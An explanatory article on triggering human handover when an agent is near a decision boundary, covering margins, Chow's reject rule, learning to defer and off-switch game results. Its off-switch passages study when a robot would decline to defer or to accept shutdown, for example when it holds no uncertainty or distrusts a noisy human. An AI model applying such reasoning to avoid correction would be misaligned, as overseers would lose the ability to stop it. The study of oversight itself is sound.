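# Using closeness to a decision boundary as a trigger for handing control to humans

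## What is a decision boundary, and what happens when an agent hands over control near one?

A decision boundary is the set of situations at which an agent's preferred action changes from one option to another. An agent is any program or machine that picks actions, such as a robot, a self-driving car, or a language model that operates software. An agent is close to a boundary when a small change in the situation would make it choose differently. Engineers have long used that closeness as a cue to stop the machine and ask a person. They reason that when an agent barely prefers one option, it is more likely to be wrong, and a human's answer is more likely to change the outcome.

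A robot that sorts items at a recycling plant can illustrate a decision boundary. A trained model uses a photograph of each item to score two actions, "recycle" and "landfill", and an arm carries out the action with the higher score. The plant accepts clean cardboard but not greasy cardboard. For a pizza box with a grease stain, the model scores "recycle" at 0.55 and "landfill" at 0.45, so the robot would recycle it. (All numbers for this robot are illustrative.) A slightly larger stain would make the scores equal, and a still larger one would send the box to landfill. The boxes with equal scores make up the decision boundary. On a chart of stain size against cardboard thickness, they would form a line, with "recycle" on one side and "landfill" on the other.

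The margin is the gap between the agent's scores for its best option and the runner-up, so the pizza box has a margin of 0.10. A clean tin can with scores of 0.98 and 0.02 has a margin of 0.96. A trigger is a rule that computes a number from the current situation and requests a human when that number crosses a threshold fixed beforehand. The simplest trigger for this robot would fire whenever the margin drops below 0.20. Each time it fires, it sends one request to a person called the supervisor. A trigger can also use numbers other than the margin, which measures closeness to the boundary only indirectly because it is a gap between scores, not the amount of grease that would change the robot's answer.

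### One handover from start to finish

The robot scores the pizza box. The trigger subtracts 0.45 from 0.55 and fires because the result, 0.10, is below 0.20. The belt stops, and a screen on the supervisor's desk shows the photograph and two buttons. The supervisor looks up from other work, sees that the grease has soaked through, and presses "landfill". The arm drops the box down the landfill chute, the system stores the photograph and the answer as a possible training example, and the belt restarts. The next item, the tin can, goes through without a request.

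Waiting for a human's answer is harder when the surroundings keep changing. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014), a robot-learning paper that first appeared in 2009, describes an agent designed for this problem. After requesting help, the agent stops acting but keeps reading its sensors and rechecks the trigger at every time step. If the scene changes so that the choice is no longer doubtful, the agent resumes without an answer. If the human answers, the agent attaches the answer to its latest sensor reading, because the human was most likely looking at that situation. This design assumes that the task can tolerate a pause, which is true of a conveyor belt but mostly not of a car at speed.

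Returning control to the agent can also need its own rule. The sorting robot gets control back as soon as the supervisor presses a button, but a person who has taken the wheel of a vehicle may keep it for many seconds. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) therefore uses one function to switch to the human and another to decide, moment by moment, whether to stay with the human. The second function compares the human's action with the action the agent would have taken, and returns control once the squared difference between them falls below a small preset value. This lets an agent use uncertainty to decide when to ask for help and agreement with the human to decide when to resume.

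Machines also ask humans for different things. In the pizza-box request, the machine listed the options and asked the human to pick one. KnowNo, a robot planner described in a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (*Physical AI*, 2026), works the same way. It reduces the possible plans to a short list and asks for help when more than one remains.

A request for confirmation is narrower, because the supervisor only approves or refuses the robot's proposal, such as "recycle". If there are two options, a refusal identifies the right one, but if there are ten, it leaves nine candidates without indicating which to choose.

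In a full handover, the supervisor takes the joystick and moves the arm. The supervisor then has to know where the arm is, what it is holding and what is coming down the belt, not just whether one box is greasy. One compromise, which looks less demanding, is for the human to supply the correct actions while the machine stays in control. Kelly and colleagues (2019) argue against this in *HG-DAgger*, which presents a method for training robots with human experts. They write that it can make the system less safe, and that it probably lowers the quality of the human's answers because people perceive a lag between their own input and the machine's movement.

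### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

The pizza box is a case of ambiguity, which is uncertainty that remains however much the agent has learned, because the situation supports more than one answer. Another thousand photographs of half-greasy boxes, labeled by staff who disagree with each other, would leave the scores near 0.5. Chernova and Veloso write that such overlap can come from inconsistent teachers, noisy sensors, or a mismatch between what the agent and the teacher can sense. For example, a supervisor at the belt can turn the box over to look for grease that an overhead camera can't see.

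Unfamiliarity is uncertainty that comes from having seen too few similar situations. Suppose a disposable e-cigarette comes down the belt, and the training photographs contained none. Its smooth, coloured casing looks like a small shampoo bottle, and the model scores "recycle" at 0.96 and "landfill" at 0.04. The margin is 0.92, so the trigger does not fire, and the robot puts the e-cigarette and its lithium battery in with the plastic bottles, though landfill would have been wrong too.

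This can happen because the model assigns every possible photograph to one side of the boundary or the other, including kinds of photograph it was never trained on. An item that is far from all the training examples may also be far from the boundary. Chernova and Veloso describe a geometric case in which the training examples form a ring around an empty region. Many classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) will report their highest confidence in the middle of that empty region. An unfamiliar item may also land near the boundary by chance, in which case a margin trigger fires.

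Ambiguity is technically called aleatoric uncertainty, and unfamiliarity is called epistemic uncertainty. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) matches the first with "ambiguity rejection", which withholds an answer when the input is close to the decision boundary, and the second with "novelty rejection", which withholds an answer when the input is far from the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides the field the same way. Chernova and Veloso gave their agent both tests. It acted alone only if its confidence was above one threshold and its distance from the most similar earlier example was below another, which they set at three times the average distance between neighbouring examples.

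A human answer also helps more with one kind of uncertainty than the other. A few labelled e-cigarettes and a third chute for batteries would probably solve the e-cigarette problem, while a label for the greasy box may be of little use beyond that one box.

### Safety limits and permission lists

A decision boundary is separate from the physical boundary of a robot's safe region. The sorting robot may well have a painted line on the floor that its arm must not cross because people walk on the other side. The arm can be within a centimetre of that line while carrying the tin can, which has a margin of 0.96, and it can be still and harmless in the middle of its cell when the pizza box has a margin of 0.10. Keeping the arm behind the line requires measuring its position and speed. Gao and colleagues accordingly list monitoring, recovery, human takeover and constraints on physical action as distinct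 safety mechanisms.

A permission list names the actions that need human approval. For example, the plant's manager might require a signature every time the robot is about to start the baler, the press that crushes the sorted material. The rule depends on the action, so it applies whether the robot's score is 0.99 or 0.51. Permission lists suit actions that nobody can undo, but they take up as much of the supervisor's attention on easy cases as on hard ones. A margin trigger doesn't account for the stakes unless the designer has built them into the scores, so a robot using one would stop the belt for a greasy box but start the baler without asking.

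### Who decides when to hand over

In the methods described so far, the machine decides when to ask for help, an arrangement roboticists call robot-gated. In a human-gated arrangement, the human watches the machine and steps in at will. Cai and colleagues describe the tradeoff. A human observer can recognise the agent's mistakes, predict where a movement is heading, and intervene less as the agent improves, but has to watch the whole time and react immediately in dangerous moments. Robot-gated requests free the human from watching, but whether the human steps in then depends entirely on the trigger.

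Cai and colleagues illustrate the risk with two moments from a driving simulator, comparing a human's decisions to intervene with a trigger based on the variance of the agent's actions. In one, the car in front suddenly turned right. The human judged a takeover necessary, but the uncertainty estimate did not predict the danger. In the other, a more proficient agent was handling a curve correctly, but the trigger still generated a request for help. The researchers chose these moments to motivate their own method, so the examples show that the mismatch occurs but give little indication of how often.

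### From cheque readers to driving lessons

The idea is older than learning robots. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 published a design for machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Ashok Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints the paper in full. A magnetic head turned each printed character into an electrical signal, and circuits compared the signal with the ideal shape of every possible character. The machine chose the character whose circuit had the highest output. Smudged print could make two outputs nearly equal, so Chow proposed rejecting the character if the second-highest output exceeded a preset fraction of the highest. This is effectively a margin trigger that uses a ratio instead of a difference. Chow offered it as one simple possibility, then derived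 an optimal rule that weighs the harm of a rejection against the harm of an error.

*Machine Recognition of Patterns* also reprints Chow's second paper, from 1970, in which rejected characters are rescanned or inspected manually. Chow worked through the case of two equally common classes whose measurements follow bell curves of the same width. The best policy there is to reject any measurement within a certain distance of the midpoint between the two averages, which creates a strip around the decision boundary. Rejection prevents some errors, but it also catches some characters that the machine would have read correctly, so the error rate usually falls by less than the reject rate rises.

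In the 1990s, researchers extended this approach from classifiers, such as cheque readers, to agents that take actions. In Clouse's 1996 "Ask for Help" framework, as Chernova and Veloso describe it, a learning agent requested advice when its quality estimates for all the available actions were roughly equal. Chernova and Veloso's own method, confidence-based autonomy, made such requests the main way for an agent to learn a task. At each step, a classifier proposes an action with a confidence score. If the confidence is too low, or the situation is too unlike earlier ones, the agent pauses and a teacher demonstrates the right action. The agent performs that action, adds it to its training data and updates its thresholds.

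Earlier systems used one hand-picked confidence threshold for every decision boundary. Chernova and Veloso show why this works badly. In one of their examples, a fixed threshold marks 28% of the points as uncertain even though the classifier separates the two groups perfectly. They gave each boundary its own threshold, equal to the classifier's average confidence on the held-out examples it misclassified at that boundary.

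They also added a human-gated half, in which the teacher could watch the agent act and, after a mistake, demonstrate what it should have done. They tested the agent on a simulated highway, where its car travelled at a fixed 60 mph among cars doing 20 to 40 mph and could only stay in lane, move left or move right. All five versions below started from the same 300 demonstrations, and the totals include them.

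| How the demonstrations came about | Demonstrations in total | Driving time in contact with another car, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher chose them, anticipating what the agent needed | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Agent requested them, one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Agent requested them, a threshold per boundary | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher corrected mistakes after they happened | 547 | 0% |
| Agent's requests (a threshold per boundary) plus teacher's corrections | 703 | 0% |

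The agent with a separate threshold for each boundary needed the fewest demonstrations. But both agents that learned only from their own requests kept hitting cars after they stopped asking, typically by merging too close to another vehicle. The agents were confident when they made these mistakes, so a trigger based on low confidence could not catch them. In the version that combined the agent's requests with the teacher's corrections, requests supplied 83% of all demonstrations. Corrections still made up 73% of the last hundred, when few uncertain cases remained and most remaining errors were confident ones.

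Using corrections alone also led to no collisions by the end of training, and it took fewer demonstrations than the combined version. But there were 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 for the combined version, and the teacher had to watch constantly. The experiment was small, and its only teacher was one of the two authors. The simulator also paused during every request, which real traffic does not do.

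Chernova and Veloso also noticed a problem with close decisions that carry no risk. An agent with an obstacle directly ahead and empty space on both sides can go left or right equally well. Human teachers choose arbitrarily in such cases, sometimes left and sometimes right, so the training data are inconsistent and the agent's confidence there stays low. The agent then keeps asking about a choice that makes no difference. More demonstrations don't fix this, so Chernova and Veloso had to extend the method to let the agent recognise such regions and store "either will do" as an answer.

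## When is a close call worth a human's time?

Asking a human makes sense only if the mistake it might prevent is likely enough and serious enough to justify the interruption. Chow's optimal rule for rejecting characters gives a way to calculate this.

### Chow's rule

Let p be the probability that the agent's preferred action is wrong, L the cost of a wrong action and c the cost of a request. If the agent acts alone, it loses p × L on average. If it asks, and the supervisor always answers correctly, it loses c. Asking is cheaper when p × L is greater than c, so the agent should ask when

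p > c / L

Suppose each request from the sorting robot costs 0.50 euros in wages and lost belt time. (All euro amounts for the robot are illustrative.) Suppose also that its scores are calibrated, so actions it scores at 0.55 are right 55% of the time. For the greasy pizza box, p is then 0.45.

If a wrongly sorted item costs the plant 0.10 euros, acting alone on this box costs 4.5 cents on average, while asking costs 50 cents. The threshold c/L is 5, and no probability exceeds 1, so the robot should never ask about any item. If a wrongly sorted item costs 1,000 euros, perhaps because the buyer would refuse a whole truckload, the threshold is 0.0005, and the robot should ask unless it is more than 99.95% sure. It should ask even about the clean tin can, which it scored at 0.98, because a 2% chance of losing 1,000 euros is an average loss of 20 euros, forty times the price of a request.

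So asking a human may be worthwhile for a confident choice and unnecessary for a near-tie. The robot's original trigger fired at any margin below 0.20. With two scores that add up to 1, a margin of 0.20 means scores of 0.60 and 0.40. That threshold is right only if c/L is 0.40, which means that each mistake costs 1.25 euros. A plant manager who picks 0.20 because it looks sensible is unknowingly assuming that cost.

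Researchers usually set the cost of an error to 1 and express the cost of a request, c, as a fraction of it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that a two-class classifier should then answer only if its more probable class has a probability above 1 − c. If c is 0.2, all that matters is whether the probability exceeds 0.8, and the difference between 0.88 and 0.96 is irrelevant. The scores therefore don't have to be accurate everywhere, as long as they fall on the correct side of the threshold. The better of two options is wrong at most half the time, so a request is never worthwhile once it costs half as much as a mistake. For the sorting robot, that rules out requests whenever mistakes cost less than one euro.

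Some mistakes are worse than others, and *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a version of the rule that accounts for this by rejecting when the expected loss from the model's answer is at least c, the loss from rejecting. This minimises the total expected loss because the total is a sum over all possible inputs, so one can choose the option with the lower expected loss for each input separately.

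Suppose a greasy box in the recycling costs 10 euros, because it soils the paper around it, and a clean box in the landfill costs 0.10 euros. For the pizza box, recycling now has an expected loss of 4.50 euros and landfill an expected loss of 5.5 cents. The robot should send the box to landfill without asking, although "recycle" is still the more probable answer. The decision boundary, where the two expected losses are equal, has moved to about 99% confidence that the box is clean. Even there, the expected loss is only about 10 cents. An agent with a safe default that costs little can therefore have no reason to ask, even when a case falls exactly on its decision boundary.

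The cost of asking also varies. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets c depend on the individual case, so it could be higher for a box that the supervisor has to pick up and turn over. *When Should AI Agents Ask* (2026) considers several tasks that share one human, where a question about one task takes attention that the others may need.

### The value of information

Chow's rule assumes that the human's answer removes all uncertainty, but many answers only reduce it. A more general measure is the value of information, which is the expected value of the agent's best action after it hears the answer, minus the expected value of its best action now. In the pizza box example, if either mistake loses L, acting now loses 0.45 × L on average and acting after a perfect answer loses nothing. The answer is therefore worth 0.45 × L, as in Chow's rule. A question is worth nothing if no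 possible answer would change the agent's action, even if the agent is very uncertain.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language-model agents. The model assigns probabilities to the things the user might want. For each question it could ask, it simulates the possible answers, re-estimates the probabilities after each one, and calculates how much the question would improve its best action on average. It asks the question with the largest average improvement if that improvement exceeds a fixed penalty per question. Otherwise, it acts.

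They tested the method on a guessing game with mixed stakes. In some rounds the agent had to identify one of 100 animals, for 1 point. In others it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases, for 10 points. The competing agents asked no questions, asked a fixed number, or kept asking until their stated confidence passed a threshold. The researchers tuned the competitors separately for each cost, while the value-of-information agent had no threshold to tune. These are the results with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash:

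| Cost per question | Best competitor after tuning | Competitor's score | Value-of-information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions every time | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

The best confidence threshold fell from 0.9 to 0.5 as the penalty for asking a question rose, as Chow's rule predicts. The value-of-information agent did better at the three lower penalties and worse at the two higher ones. At the highest penalty it could have scored 0 by asking no questions, so it probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less well calibrated for diseases, which carried most of the points, than for animals. The value-of-information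 formula removes the need to tune a threshold, but it depends on the agent's probabilities being roughly right.

### Is a tie the worst time to ask?

One objection to asking a supervisor near a decision boundary is that the choice matters least there. If an agent's scores estimate how good each action is, then two actions with equal scores are equally good as far as the agent can tell, and it can pick either one and lose nothing on average.

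Even when two options have equal average values, their true values can be very uncertain. Suppose the robot has to decide whether to sell a bale of mixed paper, and selling is equally likely to gain or lose 5 cents. Someone who knew which it was would sell only in the good case, so knowing is worth 2.5 cents on average. If the possible gain and loss are 500 euros each, the average value of selling is still zero, but knowing is worth 250 euros.

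Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) make this exact with a model in *The Off-Switch Game*. They designed it to study when a robot would let a human switch it off, but it applies to any request for approval. The robot can carry out an action (worth U to the human), switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. The human knows U and, if rational, allows the action only when U is not negative. The robot doesn't know U, and its belief about U is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s.

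Without asking, the robot can expect the larger of m and 0. If it waits, the human receives U whenever U is positive and 0 otherwise, which averages m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s). Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the share of the curve's area to the left of that point. Subtracting the first quantity from the second gives the gain from deferring:

s·φ(m/s) − |m|·Φ(−|m|/s)

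When m is 0, the robot is exactly on the boundary between acting and stopping, and the gain is about 0.40s. The gain falls to about 0.083s when m equals s and to about 0.0085s when m is twice s, so moving two standard deviations from the boundary reduces it by a factor of almost fifty. But the gain also depends on s. If s is 1 euro, checking even a perfect tie is worth only 0.40 euros, less than the 0.50 that a request costs. If s is 100 euros, checking a tie is worth 40 euros, and checking an action that looks 200 euros better than stopping is still worth 0.85 euros. A trigger that measured only m would send the first tie to a human and let the 200-euro action through.

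This partly answers the objection but also shows when it is right. Some scores are calibrated probabilities of being correct, like the sorting robot's. When two such scores are nearly equal, the agent has a high chance of error, so a small margin is informative, although the stakes still matter. Other scores are estimates of value, which can be equal either because the agent has strong evidence that the options are equally good or because it has almost no evidence about either. The margin doesn't distinguish these cases.

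The formula also applies only when the human knows U. If the supervisor has no better idea than the robot whether the buyer will accept a greasy box, a request may be worthless even when the uncertainty is large. For this reason, s should include only the uncertainty that the human can resolve. Inflating s to make an agent safer also makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot programmed to be more uncertain than its evidence warranted had a stronger incentive to defer but produced less value, and that the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

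### When the human can be wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by deferring to a rational human than by acting alone. They then consider a human who makes random errors, mostly when little is at stake. Suppose the robot's belief about U, the action's value to the human, is a normal distribution with mean m and variance s². The gain from deferring is then s² multiplied by a measure of how strongly the human's approval depends on U, minus |m| multiplied by the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it purely by chance.

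At a tie, m is 0 and the second term disappears. Deferring is then optimal no matter how noisy the human is, because a random answer between two options that look equally good does no harm on average. This is probably the best theoretical argument for using a decision boundary as a trigger. Away from the boundary, a robot with a small s and an unreliable human should make the choice itself. The paper's example is that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

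The guarantee at a tie holds only if there is no penalty for asking. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a penalty for communication, which the gain from deferring has to exceed. A robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a perfectly rational human. They also ran 1,000 simulations of a robot that learned a human's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons. Versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, but the version that kept only a single best estimate never did. This is a problem for any agent whose model outputs one value per action with no measure of its reliability.

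Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how little human error can be enough to reverse the result. In an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves 60% of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob's range is instead −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob does better by booking at once if Alice's errors reduce the value of asking by more than 0.5 on average.

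In the second case, if Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better not to ask. The same arithmetic gives a limit of about 31% in the first case. The closer Rob is to indifference, the more often Alice's answer can be misleading before asking her stops being worthwhile.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from listening. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can't make an agent expect to do worse, provided that the agent maximises expected value, is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and is free to choose after it hears the answer. If Alice's answers are misleading 2% of the time in the second case, Rob loses nothing by listening, because he will book the hotel whatever she says. This doesn't reassure Neth much. The off switch was meant to protect people from a robot with mistaken beliefs, but here the robot uses those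 same beliefs to decide whether to obey. Any trigger that takes p or s from the agent's own model has the same problem. For the e-cigarette that the robot scored at 0.96, the trigger would use a 4% chance of error when the real chance was 100%.

The human may also lack information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant with code for deleting a user's files. The code works on only one version of the operating system, either the old or the new. The assistant knows which version the code is for, but only the user knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely. Running matching code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Running old code on the new system fails harmlessly and is worth -1, while running new code on the old system crashes the computer and is worth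 -5.

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and approve on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Asking more often lowers the average here because the user must answer without seeing the code. If the assistant could include the type of code in its request, the user could approve exactly the matching pairs, and the average would be 2. The supervisor at the recycling plant needs the photograph for the same reason.

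### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a family of methods that build the human's reliability into the rule. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, describe these methods as passing a decision to a human expert when the expert is more likely than the model to be correct. Let h be the probability that the human gets this particular case wrong. Asking now costs c + h × L on average, so the agent should ask when

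p − h > c / L

The robot whose mistakes cost 1,000 euros should ask a perfect supervisor unless it is more than 99.95% sure. If the supervisor is wrong 1% of the time, that threshold falls to 98.95%. The robot is 98% sure about the tin can, so it should still ask. If the supervisor is wrong 3% of the time, the robot should decide about the tin can without asking, even with 1,000 euros at stake.

The pizza box is a near-tie, but asking for help is useful only if the supervisor can see something that the robot can't. A supervisor who looks only at the photograph might be wrong 40% of the time, compared with 45% for the robot, so the request would pay only if a mistake cost more than 10 euros. A supervisor who turns the box over might be wrong only 2% of the time, and the request would then pay if a mistake cost more than about 1.16 euros. (These error rates are illustrative too.) A margin trigger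 treats the two requests alike because it doesn't estimate h, the supervisor's error rate.

A system has to learn h from records of past human decisions, and those records go out of date. Pearson and colleagues report that deferral works less well when the data shift, because it depends on how well the model estimates its own certainty and the expert's. They therefore estimate unfamiliarity and use it to choose between deferral policies. Both versions of their approach outperformed the leading existing methods in fraud detection.

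A person's reliability also changes over time. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most earlier methods treat it as fixed, although fatigue and cognitive biases make it fluctuate. Their system uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers to decide whether to defer, and it adapted better than earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate-speech detection. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies a harsher setting, in which experts come and go and their accuracy can drift anywhere between perfect and random guessing. In one set of its experiments, the penalty for a consultation is a tenth of the penalty for an error. Even a perfect expert is then worth consulting only when the agent's own chance of error is above 10%, and an expert who has drifted down to guessing is rarely worth consulting.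 A near-tie that justifies asking a person in the morning might therefore not justify asking the same person at the end of a long shift.

### Two opposite rules from reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. It estimates the value of each available action, which is the total reward that would eventually follow. Researchers have proposed two seemingly contradictory rules for when a human should help the agent.

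In *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (Clouse, 1996), the learning agent asks for advice when the gap between its highest and lowest action values is small. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, do the opposite. Their teacher can give only a limited amount of advice, and gives it when the gap is large. They argue that if all the actions have the same value, it doesn't matter which one the student takes, whereas a large gap means that a wrong move could lose the game.

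The rules differ because Clouse uses the values of a student that is still learning, while Torrey and Taylor use those of a teacher that has already mastered the task. Close values may mean that the student hasn't yet discovered which action is better, but in the teacher's case they mean that little is at stake. Clouse's rule is therefore a rough test for uncertainty, and Torrey and Taylor's is a rough test for how much a mistake would matter. A request is worthwhile only when the learner is uncertain and a mistake would matter.

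When there are more than two actions, neither rule measures the margin, because both use the gap between the best and worst actions instead of the gap between the best two. Suppose an agent in a maze has three moves with illustrative values of 100, 99 and −500. The margin is 1, so the agent is close to a decision boundary, but the gap between best and worst is 600. Under Clouse's rule the agent would not ask for help, while Torrey and Taylor's teacher would advise it. If the values are accurate, the agent needs help only if it is about to choose the third move.

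Torrey and Taylor tested their rule with programs as both teachers and students. In the video game Pac-Man, a teacher could give advice 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. Saving the advice for moments when the gap was large usually worked slightly better than giving it all at the start, though not for every pairing of teacher and student. Waiting until the student was also about to make a mistake worked better still.

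*Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared the two rules in the same game. In the best method, a teacher watched constantly and corrected mistakes when the gap was large. After 200 games of training, students taught this way averaged 3,056 points, against 2,688 for the next best method. But the teacher had to look at about 72,000 game states, compared with at most about 6,400 in any method where the student asked for help. Asking when the student's values were close and asking when they were far apart both beat having no advice, with no significant difference between the two.

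The rules did produce different results once the student decided when to call the teacher and the teacher then decided whether to give advice. Students that called when their values were far apart learned about as well as those under constant watch, while the teacher looked at about 11% fewer states. Students that called when their values were close did worse than students that called at random half the time. Amir and colleagues explain that close values sometimes reflect uncertainty, but can also mean that no move would do much damage.

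That comparison somewhat favoured the large-gap rule, because the teacher gave advice only when its own gap was large. The teachers were also programs, and one wrong move in Pac-Man can be fatal. Amir and colleagues expect rules based on uncertainty or unfamiliarity to be more useful where an agent can easily undo its mistakes, as a robot can when it maps new territory.

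## How can an agent measure how close it is?

The cheapest measures use the scores that the agent's model already produces when it chooses an action. Three of them work on probabilities. If p₁ is the probability of the preferred action and p₂ that of the runner-up, they are:

- highest probability: p₁
- margin: p₁ − p₂
- entropy: −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, summed over all the actions

A low top probability, a small margin, or high entropy suggests doubt. Entropy is 0 bits when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely, which gives 1.58 bits for three actions.

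With only two options, the three measures always rank cases in the same order, because p₁ determines the rest. A third option can break the agreement. Suppose the recycling plant has added a battery chute, and the robot scores a second greasy pizza box and a musical greeting card, which is mostly cardboard but has a small battery inside. (The numbers are illustrative.)

| | Pizza box | Greeting card | Which looks more doubtful? |
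|---|---|---|---|
| Recycle | 0.50 | 0.45 | |
| Landfill | 0.48 | 0.27 | |
| Battery chute | 0.02 | 0.28 | |
| Highest probability | 0.50 | 0.45 | Card |
| Margin | 0.02 | 0.17 | Pizza box |
| Entropy | 1.12 bits | 1.54 bits | Card |

A trigger that fires at margins below 0.10 would stop the belt for the pizza box and let the card through. But if the scores are calibrated, the robot has a 55% chance of being wrong about the card and a 50% chance of being wrong about the box. When all mistakes are equally bad, Chow's rule depends only on the highest probability, so the card should go to the supervisor first. The margin is the best of the three measures at finding near-ties, but with more than two options, a near-tie is not always the decision most likely to be wrong.

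Entropy has a different weakness. If an agent gives 80% to one action and 1% to each of twenty others, the entropy is 1.59 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss between two actions. A trigger based on entropy would treat the choice that is right 80% of the time as more doubtful than the coin toss. This matters most for agents with many possible actions, such as language models.

The fourth score, for agents that estimate values instead of probabilities, is the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions. Values have no fixed scale, so a gap of 2 points may matter much more in one game than in another. Designers sometimes convert values into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides each value by a constant called the temperature, raises e to the result, and rescales the answers to add up to 1. With two actions and a gap of 2, a temperature of 1 gives the better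 action 88%, while a temperature of 10 gives it 55%. These percentages mostly reflect the designer's choice of temperature, so they can't be treated as the chance that the action is right until somebody checks them against outcomes.

### A score gap is not a distance

Most neural network classifiers also use softmax, which converts their raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. The first pizza box, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, has a gap of 0.2 between its logits. The amount of extra grease needed to change the robot's choice also depends on how quickly that gap shrinks as the grease spreads.

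Kiseleva (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, gives the usual first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary:

distance ≈ |s₁ − s₂| / ‖∇(s₁ − s₂)‖

Here s₁ and s₂ are the raw scores of the top two options. The gradient ∇ lists how fast the gap between them changes with each part of the input, and its size ‖∇‖ is the rate of change in the steepest direction. Suppose only the width of the stain matters and two boxes each have a gap of 0.2, so a margin trigger treats them as equally close to the boundary. If each extra centimetre of stain changes the first box's gap by 0.1, that box is 2 centimetres from the boundary. If the rate for the second box is 4 per centimetre, it is only 0.05 centimetres away, and half a millimetre of grease would flip the decision.

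The estimate is exact if the scores change at a constant rate, but in a neural network they usually don't. *Neural Expansion* (2026) derives the exact distance along a chosen direction, which includes a remainder term that the first-order formula leaves out. This term can be large when the boundary is far away or the scores curve sharply.

One remedy is to repeat the estimate. Suppose each extra centimetre of grease has less effect than the one before, so that after t centimetres the gap is 0.2 − 0.1t + 0.01t². The first estimate is 2 centimetres, but at 2 centimetres the robot still prefers "recycle" by 0.04. Estimating again from there gives 2.67 centimetres, and a third estimate gives 2.76, which is correct to two decimal places. *DeepFool* (2015) repeats straight-line approximations in this way to find small changes that alter an image classifier's answer.

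Changes to the model can also push a case across the boundary. Kiseleva studied quantisation, which shrinks a neural network by storing its numbers with fewer bits. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, 6-bit storage lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. But it changed 5.3% of all decisions on test images, and 24.5% of the decisions with small margins. An engineer who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of these changes. If a team compresses a model after setting its trigger, the trigger may fire on different cases.

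Computing the true distance for a large network is impractical, but an agent could use the score gap instead if it ranked cases in the same order. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a model margin-consistent if a smaller gap between the top two logits always goes with a smaller distance to the boundary. They prove that a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for any chosen distance, some threshold on the gap perfectly separates the images closer than that distance from the rest.

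They then tested 32 image classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes. For each of 10,000 test images, they used an attack program to search for the smallest change that altered the answer. They ranked the images by this distance and by score gap, and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.85, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Ignoring ties, the two measures order about 92% of image pairs the same way at a correlation of 0.85, and about 64% at 0.28, which is not much better than guessing.

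The difference between models would affect how many false alarms a supervisor receives. Ngnawé and colleagues counted an image as fragile if changing each colour value by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 could flip the answer. In the best model, a score-gap threshold that caught 95% of fragile images also flagged 12% of the sturdy ones. In the two worst, such a threshold flagged about 83% of the sturdy ones. Only those two models had correlations between score gap and distance below 0.68, and a small extra network trained to predict distance raised their correlations to 0.57 and 0.62. The score gap was therefore a decent substitute for distance in most of these models, but an engineer could not have identified the exceptions from their accuracy.

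These results may not carry over to ordinary networks. Ngnawé and colleagues note that in a model without such training, practically every image can lie close to the boundary, so distance doesn't help pick out the doubtful ones. They also point out that a fragile decision isn't necessarily wrong, since an image just on the correct side of the boundary is as fragile as one just on the wrong side.

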